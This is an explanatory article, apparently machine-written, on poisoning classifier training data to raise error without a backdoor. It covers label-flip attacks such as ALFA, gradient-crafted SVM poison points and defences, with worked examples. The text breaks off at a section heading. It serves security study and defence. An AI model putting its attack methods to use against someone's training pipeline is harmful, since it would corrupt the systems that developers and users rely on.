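# Data poisoning that lowers classifier accuracy without a backdoor

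## What it means to poison a classifier's accuracy

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples or changes the labels or contents of existing ones, and someone else then trains a model on the result. In the oldest form of the attack, the attacker only wants the model to make more mistakes on the ordinary inputs it receives in use.

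A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, such as harmless ("benign") and malicious files. Its developer runs a learning algorithm that fits a rule to a training set, a collection of examples that each pair measured features with a label. The rule usually computes a score f(x) for an input x and gives one label above a cut-off and the other below it. The inputs at which the label switches form the decision boundary, which is a single number for one feature, a line or curve for two, and a surface for more. Developers judge the classifier by its test error, the share of inputs it gets wrong in a test set that they kept out of training.

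Much of the research on poisoning targets the support vector machine (SVM). Training an SVM balances making the margin between two classes wide against penalties for points on the wrong side of it. In the simplest version, the score is f(x) = w·x + b, where the weights w and the offset b come from training, and the label y is +1 or −1. The penalty for one example is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). It is zero for an example on the correct side of the margin and grows linearly with the example's distance past it. Training minimises ½‖w‖² + C · (sum of the hinge losses). A small ‖w‖ means a wide margin, and the constant C sets how heavily violations are penalised.

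### One file that moves the boundary

Suppose a malware detector gives each file a suspicion score. Three benign files score 0, 1 and 2, and three malicious files score 8, 9 and 10. A simple learning algorithm averages the scores in each class and puts its threshold midway between the two averages. The benign mean is 1 and the malicious mean is 9, so the threshold is 5 and the detector classifies all six files correctly.

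An attacker now adds one training file with a score of 29 and the label "benign", leaving the six original files unchanged. The benign mean rises to (0 + 1 + 2 + 29)/4 = 8, the malicious mean stays at 9, and the threshold moves to 8.5. The detector now misses the malicious file that scores 8, and it would also miss any new malicious file that scores between 5 and 8.5.

If the inserted file scores z, the threshold is 4.875 + z/8, so a single file can push it as far as the attacker likes if z has no upper limit. If inserted files can score at most 10, one file at 10 moves the threshold only to 6.125, and the detector still classifies all six original files correctly. The attacker would need seven such files to get the malicious file that scores 8 past the detector, because six bring the threshold to exactly 8 and the seventh brings it to 8.15.

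The damage therefore depends on the poisoning budget and the feasible set. The poisoning budget is the number of poisoned examples as a share of the training data, which can mean either the clean set or the clean and poisoned sets combined. One poisoned file added to six clean ones is 17 percent of the clean set but 14 percent of the combined set, and seven poisoned files are 117 percent of the clean set but 54 percent of the combined set. The feasible set consists of the examples an attacker can insert, given the input format and any filter the defender applies. Removing training examples that look anomalous before training starts is called data sanitization. A ceiling of 10 on the score is a crude form of it, and here it raises the number of poisoned files the attacker needs from one to seven.

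An SVM responds to the same files in much the same way. With C = 1 and clean data, its score is f(x) = (x − 5)/3, the boundary lies at 5, and every hinge loss is zero. Under this rule, the file at 29 with the benign label would have a loss of 9. Training instead finds a constant score of −1 for every input, which has a total loss of only 6, and the detector then labels all three malicious files as benign. With the inserted file at 10, the boundary moves from 5 to 5.5 and no original file changes sides.

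### General error, chosen inputs and triggers

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants to raise the model's error on ordinary test inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to show a behaviour only when an input carries a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker has chosen, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify a few chosen inputs without a trigger and with little change on other inputs.

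An indiscriminate attacker needs to do nothing more after training, because the model already misclassifies more of the ordinary inputs it receives. A targeted attacker doesn't alter test inputs either, but must choose the target inputs beforehand. A backdoor attacker still has to add the trigger to an input. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

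Indiscriminate poisoning, unlike targeted poisoning and backdoors, can be detected by checking a model's accuracy on clean data. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect it because standard performance metrics fall so far. Cinà and colleagues consider it useless to a dishonest contractor who trains models for others, since the customer would check the model's accuracy on held-out data and reject it.

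Both indiscriminate and targeted poisoning can move the decision boundary. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), Cinà and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier of dogs and parrots. Swapping labels between the classes skews the whole boundary, and errors rise everywhere along it. A targeted attack bends the boundary around one particular dog, so that the model classifies it as a parrot. This requires a flexible model. The threshold detector can't bend its boundary around a single file, so an attacker who cares only about the file at 8 must also let through everything else between 5 and the new threshold.

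In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) distinguish types of poisoning by two sets of inputs, those on which the attacker wants errors (target damage) and those on which accuracy must stay intact (the constraint on collateral damage). In indiscriminate poisoning, the first set is the whole data distribution and the second is empty. In targeted poisoning, the first set is a short list of inputs and the second is everything else. In a backdoor attack, the first set is inputs with the trigger and the second is inputs without it. Under these definitions, the boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, attack whole subpopulations, meaning clusters of similar inputs. With 126 poisoned points, they raised the error on one subpopulation of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, to 74 percent, while accuracy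 outside it stayed close to that of the clean model.

Many papers call indiscriminate poisoning an "availability attack" because legitimate users lose a system they can rely on, but others use the term differently. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, applied "availability" to any attack that makes a filter block legitimate mail, even a single message. Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, reserve "availability attack" for imperceptible changes to existing training images, usually all of them, and treat indiscriminate poisoning separately. Papers also disagree on how to classify backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts them as targeted attacks, while *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) lists them as a separate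 category.

### What the attacker knows and can touch

The file at 29 works so well because the detector uses averages. If its developer had used medians, the benign median would have risen only from 1 to 1.5 and the threshold from 5 to 5.25. An attacker who does not know the algorithm may use the whole poisoning budget on points that barely affect the classifier.

Cinà and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into the clean training data, the model (with its learning algorithm and settings) and the test data. An attack made with full knowledge of the system is called white-box, and one made with almost none is called black-box. Vassilev and colleagues call the range between them grey-box. Research on poisoning mostly assumes full knowledge. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows both the algorithm and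 the training data. They conceded that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, but defended the assumption as a worst-case analysis. A real attacker could collect a substitute training set from the same source, train a stand-in model on it, craft the poison against that model and hope that the effect carries over to the real one. Jagielski and colleagues study roughly this situation, with an attacker who never sees the victim's training data but holds a separate sample from the same distribution.

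A targeted attacker has to know the exact test inputs to be misclassified, while an indiscriminate attacker needs only a general idea of what future inputs will look like.

Attackers also differ in their access to the data. The weakest common assumption is injection, in which the attacker can only contribute new examples, which the developer may not collect. This is plausible wherever training data comes from the open internet or from users. An attacker with access to the labelling process can flip labels, which changes an example's label but not its features. An attacker who can edit stored or published examples can alter their features. If every poisoned example keeps a label that looks correct, the attack is clean-label poisoning. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* treats label flips and clean-label changes as special cases of a stronger attack,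 in which the attacker may replace training examples outright.

Attackers who target malware detectors often have difficulty getting the labels they want. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods then assign the labels. The attacker in the threshold example had an easier task, because in practice an antivirus product would be unlikely to label a file with a suspicion score of 29 as benign.

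### Attacks before 2012

In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li published theoretical bounds on the error that an adversary can cause by controlling a given fraction of a training set. The first attacks on actual security software came in 2006 and targeted programs that learn to recognise internet worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine.

One such program, Polygraph, collected suspicious network traffic, looked for strings of bytes that the samples shared, and turned those strings into a signature for blocking the worm. Its developers had reported that it coped with a pool in which 80 percent of the samples were noise. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, defeated it with only 50 percent noise. Their worm sends a decoy with every copy of itself. The decoy shares some random strings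 with that particular copy but lacks the bytes the worm needs to break in. Polygraph merges samples greedily, starting with the pair whose common strings are rarest in innocent traffic, so it pairs each worm with its own decoy and builds signatures from the random strings. Polygraph failed at a lower noise level when the noise was designed to mislead it, which is why robustness to random errors gives little assurance against an attacker.

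Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, showed that correct labels stop decoys, which are not worms, but don't stop an attacker from poisoning the worm samples themselves. The worm's author chooses α irrelevant strings and includes each one in any given copy of the worm with probability p. The learner sees s copies and keeps every string that all of them share, which on average leaves α·pˢ irrelevant strings in the signature. A later copy that lacks any one of these gets through. The expected share of missed worms is 1 − p^(α·pˢ), which peaks at p = e^(−1/s). With 400 strings, 200 samples and p = 0.995, the signature misses about 52 percent. By their analysis, such attacks could let a worm infect 33 percent of vulnerable machines when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5 percent.

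The clearest early case of indiscriminate poisoning is a 2008 study in which Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. The recipient's system correctly labels them as spam and trains on them, which raises the spam scores of those words. For example, a word that occurs in 100 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 5,000 spam messages has a raw spam score of 0.09. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages that all contain the word, the score is 0.52.

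An attack built from the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups made the SpamBayes filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1 percent of the training set (101 messages added to 10,000 clean ones). SpamBayes can also return the verdict "unsure", and it is unclear from the paper's text whether the 36 percent includes those verdicts. The attack looks larger when measured in words. At 2 percent of the messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a white-box attack, but that seems too strong for its simplest version, an English dictionary pasted into an email, because the sender needs to know little more than the victim's language and that the filter learns from words.

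The same study contains an early targeted attack, although Cinà and colleagues date targeted poisoning to 2017. The attacker tries to get one future message, such as a competitor's bid, sent to the spam folder by sending spam that contains words the bid is likely to use. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30 percent of the words changed the classification of 60 percent of the target messages.

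Between 2006 and 2010, other researchers poisoned anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. One group attacked a detector of unusual network packets. Each of these early attacks relied on insight into one particular program. According to Cinà and colleagues, there was no common mathematical formulation until 2012, when researchers wrote the choice of which labels to flip as a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution to another optimisation. The attacker chooses the data, the victim trains a model on it, and the attacker's success depends on that model.

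## Flipping the labels of training examples

In the simplest version of this problem, the attacker can only flip labels. An attacker can do this without breaking into a database. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) cites collaborative spam filters, which learn from their users' reports, and PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that asks users to check its verdicts. Flipping adds no examples, so the poisoning budget is the same share of the clean set as of the combined set.

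### Why the choice of label matters

In the six-file malware detector described above, the clean SVM is f(x) = (x − 5)/3. Suppose the attacker can relabel one malicious file as benign. Under the clean rule, the hinge loss after relabeling would be 2 for the file at 8 and 8/3 for the file at 10. The larger loss suggests that the file at 10 is the better choice, because training would change the rule more to reduce it.

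Retraining with C = 1 gives the opposite result. With the file at 10 flipped, the boundary moves only from 5 to 5.5, and the detector still catches all three malicious files. With the file at 8 flipped, the boundary can fall anywhere between 8 and 9, since every position in that range gives the same objective value, and the detector misses the file at 8. The SVM can fit a benign label at 8 by moving the boundary past that one file. Fitting a benign label at 10 would also misclassify the files at 8 and 9, so the boundary stays below all three.

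With two flips, flipping the more distant files does more damage. Flipping 8 and 9 puts the boundary between 9 and 10, so the detector misses two files. Flipping 9 and 10 leaves the file at 8 as the only malicious example. The SVM then gives every file a score of −1 and misses all three malicious files. The effect of a flip depends on the other flips and on how the learner fits the changed labels, so an attacker can't choose the best flips simply by ranking the examples by their loss under the clean classifier.

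### Searching for the most damaging flips

In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) used a guided random search to choose which labels to flip. The search draws many candidate sets of flips, trains an SVM on each and keeps the set that produces the highest test error. It favours flipping examples that the clean SVM classifies confidently, because these have no influence on the clean boundary but can have a large influence once their labels are flipped. It also draws a random plane through the data and favours flipping positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other, so that together the flips rotate the boundary.

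Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, formulated label flipping as a bilevel optimisation problem. Let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise, and let cᵢ be the cost of that flip. The attacker chooses z to maximise the total test-set loss of the classifier trained on the flipped data, while keeping Σ cᵢzᵢ within a budget. Solving this exactly requires searching through combinations of labels. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and the researchers gave up on an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation.

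Their method, ALFA, makes the search tractable by changing the attacker's goal. It looks for labels that the clean classifier fits badly and the retrained classifier fits well. Each example enters the problem twice, once with its true label and once with the opposite label, and a weight qᵢ marks which copy the victim receives. ALFA then minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ qᵢ(εᵢ − ξᵢ),

where ξᵢ is the hinge loss of copy i under the clean classifier and εᵢ its loss under the new one. The weights should be 0 or 1, but ALFA lets them take any value in between. It can then alternate between two easy steps. With the weights fixed, finding the classifier is ordinary SVM training with weighted examples. With the classifier fixed, finding the weights is a linear programme. Neither step can raise the objective, and the process usually settles within 5 to 10 rounds. At the end, ALFA flips the labels with the largest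 weights.

With one flip allowed in the six-file example, ALFA first flips 10, which ties with 0 for the largest loss under the clean SVM. After retraining, flipping 10 lowers the objective by 0.38 compared with leaving its label alone, while flipping 8 lowers it by 0.57. ALFA then switches to 8 and stays there, so retraining corrects the mistake of choosing by loss under the clean SVM alone.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues compared ALFA with three other heuristics:

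- The hyperplane-tilting method revises the 2011 search. It keeps the candidate set that turns the boundary through the largest angle, instead of measuring test error directly.
- The continuous-label method lets labels take values between or beyond −1 and +1, follows the gradient of the attacker's objective, and converts the most changed labels into real flips as it goes.
- The correlated-clusters method starts from several random single flips and grows each into a group, adding the flip that raises the error most among a random sample of candidates. It discards the weakest groups along the way.

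A simpler approach is to choose flips one at a time. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) try flipping each remaining label, retrain the classifier each time, and keep the flip that most reduces its performance on a separate validation set. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples this way takes 1,810 training runs, whereas testing every possible combination would take about 5 × 10²⁰.

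All of these attacks are white-box. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that in 2017 Zhao and colleagues extended chosen label flips to linear models that the attacker cannot inspect, including logistic regression.

### Chosen and random flips on SVMs

The experiments compare straight boundaries with curved ones. A kernel SVM computes its score as f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b, where αᵢ is a weight between 0 and C for training example i and k measures how similar two inputs are. Examples with a positive weight are called support vectors, and the others have no effect on the score. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), decreases with distance, so each support vector mostly affects the scores of nearby inputs and the boundary can curve.

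Xiao, Xiao and Eckert first used two artificial datasets, one divided by a straight line and the other by a parabola. They flipped 20 of 100 training labels and measured the error on 800 test points. Besides ALFA and random flips, they tried flipping the labels of the examples nearest to the boundary and of those furthest from it.

| Data and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
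|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight line, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabola, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabola, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

Random label flips did almost no harm to a linear SVM on data that suited it, but they nearly doubled the error of the RBF classifier on the parabola data. ALFA multiplied that classifier's original error by eight.

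The researchers then took ten real datasets, with 200 training examples from each, and measured what share of the labels had to be flipped to reach 50 percent error, which is no better than guessing on their balanced test sets. For a linear SVM, it took 37 to 47 percent with random flips, depending on the dataset, and 17 to 44 percent with ALFA. For an RBF SVM, it took 7 to 42 percent with random flips and 2 to 22 percent with ALFA. The 2 percent figure comes from a dataset on which the RBF classifier's error was above 35 percent before any flips, so the attack had to add less than 15 percentage points.

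With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. With the linear kernel, flipping the furthest examples first needed fewer flips than ALFA on four datasets and the same number on a fifth. Part of the RBF kernel's weakness also comes from the tiny training sets. As the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples, the share of labels that ALFA had to flip rose on nine of the ten datasets with the RBF kernel but stayed roughly constant with the linear kernel.

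The 2015 experiments used larger training sets of 500 examples from five real datasets and tuned the SVM's settings by cross-validation. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the four optimised methods came close to 50 percent error, while random, nearest and furthest flips barely reached 30 percent. The correlated clusters method did the most damage overall but took far more computing time. The optimised attacks were about as effective against linear SVMs as against RBF ones, another reason to doubt that curved boundaries are always much easier to poison.

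The two papers report different results for flipping distant examples. In 2012, flipping the furthest examples raised the RBF classifier's error on the straight-line data from 3.2 to 26.5 percent. In a similar 2015 test, the error rose only from 2.25 to 2.4 percent. The later test flipped 10 percent of labels instead of 20 and had twice as many training points, which may explain much of the gap. A curved boundary can also bend around a few distant wrong labels without changing elsewhere. The correlated clusters attack avoids this by choosing flips for their combined effect. On the parabola data, it raised the RBF classifier's error from 2.5 to 21.75 percent, also with 20 flips.

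Earlier theoretical work had recommended kernels with bounded values, such as the RBF kernel, as protection against tampered training data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that these kernels don't protect against label flips. Bounded kernels limit the influence of extreme feature values, which an attacker who only flips labels doesn't need.

### Why random flips often do little harm

Suppose a share p of the files with certain features is malicious. If noise flips every label with the same probability η, the share with a malicious label becomes p(1 − 2η) + η. As long as η is below one half, this share is above one half exactly when p is. The majority label therefore stays correct everywhere, and a flexible learner with enough data would still find the right boundary. In the six-file detector, flips on opposite sides of the boundary also cancel. Flipping the file at 10 moves the boundary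 to 5.5, and flipping the file at 0 as well moves it back to 5.

One-sided flips don't cancel out. If the attacker relabels only malicious files, again with probability η, the share with a malicious label falls from p to p(1 − η). At η = 0.2, the majority label changes to benign wherever p is between 50 and 62.5 percent. This matters little if the classes barely overlap, because few files fall in that range. An attacker who also chooses where to flip can do much more damage, since flipping 10 percent of all labels is enough to reverse every label in a region that holds 10 percent of the data. No amount of correct data from elsewhere restores the majority in that region.

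Real training sets are finite, so even uniform noise lowers accuracy somewhat. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* measured the drop for logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. It used two collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with ten classes. The experimenters picked training images uniformly at random and gave each a random wrong label. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

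| Dataset and model | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
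| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

With ten classes, random flips are divided among nine wrong labels instead of one. At a 20 percent flip rate, 80 percent of the examples in a class keep their true label, and each wrong label gets about 2 percent. The random forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy at every flip rate. The linear models lost between 2 and 7 points, probably because they had 784 pixel features and only 8,000 training images, so they could fit some of the noise.

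The small differences in the table mean little. The study used a single random seed and 2,000 test images per dataset, so an accuracy of 94 percent has a standard error of about half a percentage point. This sampling error probably also explains why some models did slightly better with more flips. The paper warns against concluding that random forests resist poisoning in general, and it did not test them against chosen flips.

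Paudice and colleagues also flipped 20 percent of labels with their one-at-a-time search, but in two-class problems with only 100 training examples. This multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset, by 6.0 on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and by 4.5 on a spam dataset.

### Defences against label flips

Biggio and colleagues paired their 2011 attack with a correction to the kernel. Standard SVM training finds the weights αᵢ by minimising ½ Σ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σ αᵢ. The correction assumes that chance flips each label independently with probability μ, and it replaces each product yᵢyⱼ with its expected value. For two different examples, this multiplies the product by (1 − 2μ)², which is 0.64 at μ = 0.1. For an example paired with itself, the product stays at 1. Large weights on single examples therefore add relatively more to the objective, so training spreads influence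 over more examples. This addresses the SVM's reliance on a subset of its training data, a weakness that *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* also identifies. But an attacker who chooses which labels to flip violates the assumption of independent noise. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that the corrected SVM withstood random flips but that ALFA still degraded it greatly.

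Paudice and colleagues proposed relabelling instead. Their defence gives each training example the most common label among its k nearest neighbours, provided a large enough share of them have that label. This should correct many damaging flips, because the flipped examples often lie deep inside the other class, where their neighbours have a different label. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the defended classifier performed about as well as on clean data for the cancer and spam datasets, and only slightly worse for the digits. On clean data the defence lowered accuracy a little, because it also relabels genuine examples where the classes overlap. Paudice and colleagues expect these mistakes to fall about equally on both classes and so do little harm. They chose k using 100 trusted validation examples, which is generous given that the training set also contained only 100.

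Relabelling examples to match their neighbours fails when the flipped labels are close together. Suppose the six-file detector relabels a file whenever its two nearest neighbours share a different label. If the attacker flips only the file at 8, the defence restores the correct label because the files at 9 and 10 still have it. If the attacker flips 9 and 10 instead, the defence changes the label of the file at 8 to match them, which removes the last malicious label from the training set. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives an algorithm, with provable guarantees, for choosing which labels to flip when attacking nearest-neighbour classifiers themselves.

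The check's accuracy also depends on the features used to find the nearest neighbours. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, ran the same check on image features from two networks. It ranked a flipped example as more suspicious than a clean one 97 percent of the time using features from a network trained without those labels, but only 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance, using features from a network trained on the flipped labels. Their flips planted a backdoor, so the figures may not apply to indiscriminate poisoning.

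*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) introduces FLORAL, a more recent defence that attacks the SVM during training. In each round, a simulated attacker flips the labels of a random subset of the training examples with the largest weights αᵢ. The SVM takes one small training step on the altered labels, and the next round starts from the new weights. The classifier therefore can't depend heavily on any one label for long.

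Bal and colleagues compared FLORAL with the other two defences on Moon, a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, and on film reviews from IMDB, which a language model had converted into numerical features. They set the older defences' parameters to match the actual flip rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. The table shows the test accuracy of RBF SVMs at the end of training.

| Training labels | Plain SVM | Kernel correction | Relabelling | FLORAL |
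|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, clean | 96.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Moon, 10% flipped | 90.0% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Moon, 20% flipped | 77.1% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| IMDB, clean | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| IMDB, 25% flipped | 88.9% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| IMDB, 40% flipped | 85.8% | 85.2% | 70.6% | 86.4% |

On clean Moon data, relabelling lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, the kernel correction by 2.8 and FLORAL by 0.2. None of them noticeably lowered accuracy on clean IMDB data. The two older defences, relabelling and the kernel correction, didn't help at the flip rates shown here, and relabelling made accuracy much worse on IMDB at 40 percent. FLORAL's advantage was large on Moon at 20 percent but less than one point on IMDB, where a plain SVM already kept most of its accuracy. FLORAL also kept higher accuracy than the alternatives when Bal and colleagues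 tested it against ALFA, the tilting method and the one-at-a-time search, though they caution that its performance may vary under other attacks.

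## Crafting training points against support vector machines

An attacker who can add training examples, rather than only flip the labels of existing ones, can choose their features and so put a mislabelled point where it does the most harm. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* gives a method for finding such a place. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov start from a mislabelled example and move it in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss of the retrained SVM, which they derive from the mathematics of SVM training. In 2022, ten years after publication, the paper won the Test of Time award of the International Conference on Machine Learning. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee considered it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning.

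### The attacker's objective

The attacker adds one example with a fixed label y_c and chooses only its features x_c. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov call the class given by y_c the attacking class and the other the attacked class. For instance, if the added file is labeled "benign", malicious files are the attacked class.

The attacker also holds a validation set, a separate labelled sample from the same source as the training data. The aim is to choose x_c so as to maximise

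L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)),

where the sum runs over the validation examples and f is the SVM trained on the clean data plus the added example. This is again a bilevel problem, because f changes whenever x_c does.

The attacker wants to raise the error rate, but the error rate is based on a count of mistakes, so it stays constant under most small moves of x_c and then jumps. This means it usually doesn't show which way to move x_c. The attacker uses the hinge loss instead, which changes gradually and usually rises when the error rate does. The attacker measures this loss on data outside the training set because the goal is to cause mistakes on new inputs. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a later account of the attack, explains that measuring the loss on the training set would require an extra regularisation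 term.

With two features, an attacker could try the added point at every position on a grid, retraining the SVM each time. With 784 pixels, even a grid with two values per pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ positions. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov therefore use gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the point a step in the direction in which L rises fastest. L can have several peaks, and this search may stop at a low one. A recent paper, *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, instead uses global optimisation on the same kind of problem for another linear classifier.

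### Three groups of training points

To compute the gradient, the attacker has to know how the trained classifier changes when x_c moves. The SVM's score is f(x) = Σ αⱼyⱼk(x, xⱼ) + b, so the attacker must work out how the weights αⱼ and the offset b change. Let gᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ) − 1, which is positive when example i is on the correct side of its margin and negative when it violates the margin. After training, every example belongs to one of three groups.

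| Group | Weight | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | αᵢ = 0 | gᵢ > 0, beyond the margin on the correct side |
| Margin support vectors | 0 < αᵢ < C | gᵢ = 0, exactly on the margin |
| Error support vectors | αᵢ = C | gᵢ < 0, inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary |

The weights must also have the same total in each class, so that Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Together, these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions for SVM training, and any classifier that satisfies them is a solution.

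An example's weight acts like a force pushing the boundary away from that example. Reserve points exert no force. Error support vectors exert the maximum force, C, however badly the classifier fits them. Margin support vectors exert just enough force to stay on the margin, so their weights adjust when something else changes.

In the clean six-file detector, the files at 2 and 8 are margin support vectors with a weight of 1/18 each, and the other four are reserve points. Adding a file at 10 with the benign label turns that file and the malicious file at 8 into error support vectors with a weight of 1 each. The margin support vectors are now the files at 2 and 9, with a weight of about 0.33 each. Their scores must be −1 and +1, so the rule is f(x) = (2/7)(x − 5.5) and the boundary is at 5.5.

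### How the classifier responds to a small move

The derivation is based on a method for training SVMs one example at a time. In *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, Cauwenberghs and Poggio gradually raise the weight of a new example from zero and adjust the other weights so that the old examples keep satisfying the optimality conditions. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov apply the same idea to an example that changes position.

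Suppose x_c moves so little that no example changes group. Then reserve points keep a weight of 0 and error support vectors keep a weight of C. The added point has the wrong label and sits among examples of the other class, so it is normally an error support vector and its weight α_c also stays at C. Only the weights of the margin support vectors and the offset b can change.

Let Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), let the subscript s stand for the margin support vectors, and let ∂ mean the rate of change as x_c moves along one feature. Each margin support vector must stay on the margin, so its g must remain zero. The move changes g directly, by changing the similarity between that support vector and the added point. The new weights and offset have to cancel this effect:

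Q_ss ∂α + y_s ∂b + α_c ∂Q_sc = 0.

The weights must also remain balanced:

y_s · ∂α = 0.

With n margin support vectors, this makes n + 1 linear equations for n + 1 unknowns, namely the n weight changes and the change in b. Multiplying the first equation by the inverse of Q_ss expresses ∂α in terms of ∂b. Putting that into the second equation gives

∂b = −(α_c/ζ) v · ∂Q_sc,

∂α = −α_c Q_ss⁻¹ ∂Q_sc − v ∂b,

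where v = Q_ss⁻¹ y_s and ζ = y_s · v.

The attacker can now work out what happens to a validation example k. Its g changes by

∂gₖ = Qₖₛ ∂α + yₖ ∂b + α_c ∂Qₖ_c.

The first two terms come from the SVM's adjustment and the third from the added point. If a validation example's hinge loss is positive, it equals −gₖ, and the other examples contribute nothing. The rate of change of L is therefore −Σ ∂gₖ over the examples with positive loss. The attacker repeats this calculation for every feature to get the full gradient, but needs to invert Q_ss only once per step.

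Biggio, Nelson and Laskov left a minus sign out of their final formula, so following it as printed would reduce the loss that the attack is meant to increase. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives a compact version with the correct sign. The formula is exact only while the added point is an error support vector. If the point lies on the margin, its own optimality condition depends on its similarity to every support vector, and the published equations omit most of those terms.

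Every part of the gradient is proportional to α_c. If the added point moves outside the margin on the side that matches its label, it becomes a reserve point, α_c falls to zero and the search stalls. A large C helps the attack because it allows a single example to influence the SVM more. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* compares linear SVMs with C = 0.01 and C = 100 on images of the digits 8 and 9. With 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisoned ones (25 percent of the clean set, 20 percent of the combined set), the SVM with the larger C was more vulnerable.

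### Which moves change the boundary

For a linear SVM, the equations show which movements of the added point change the weight vector w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Moving the point shifts w in proportion to the movement, but changes in the margin support vectors' coefficients αᵢ can cancel any part of that shift that lies along the differences between those vectors' positions. Only the part perpendicular to all those differences remains.

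The six-file detector shows both effects. If the added file moves from 10 to 11, the margin support vectors at 2 and 9 each gain 1/7 in weight. This cancels the effect of the move, so the boundary stays at 5.5 and the gradient is zero.

Now suppose that each file has a second feature, which is 0 for all six original files and v for the added one. The margin support vectors don't differ in this feature, so they can't offset the added file's effect on its weight. The score becomes (2/7)(x₁ − 5.5) − v·x₂. A malicious validation file with features (8, 1) then scores 5/7 − v and has a hinge loss of 2/7 + v. The detector misses it once v exceeds 5/7.

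### Why the steps have to be small

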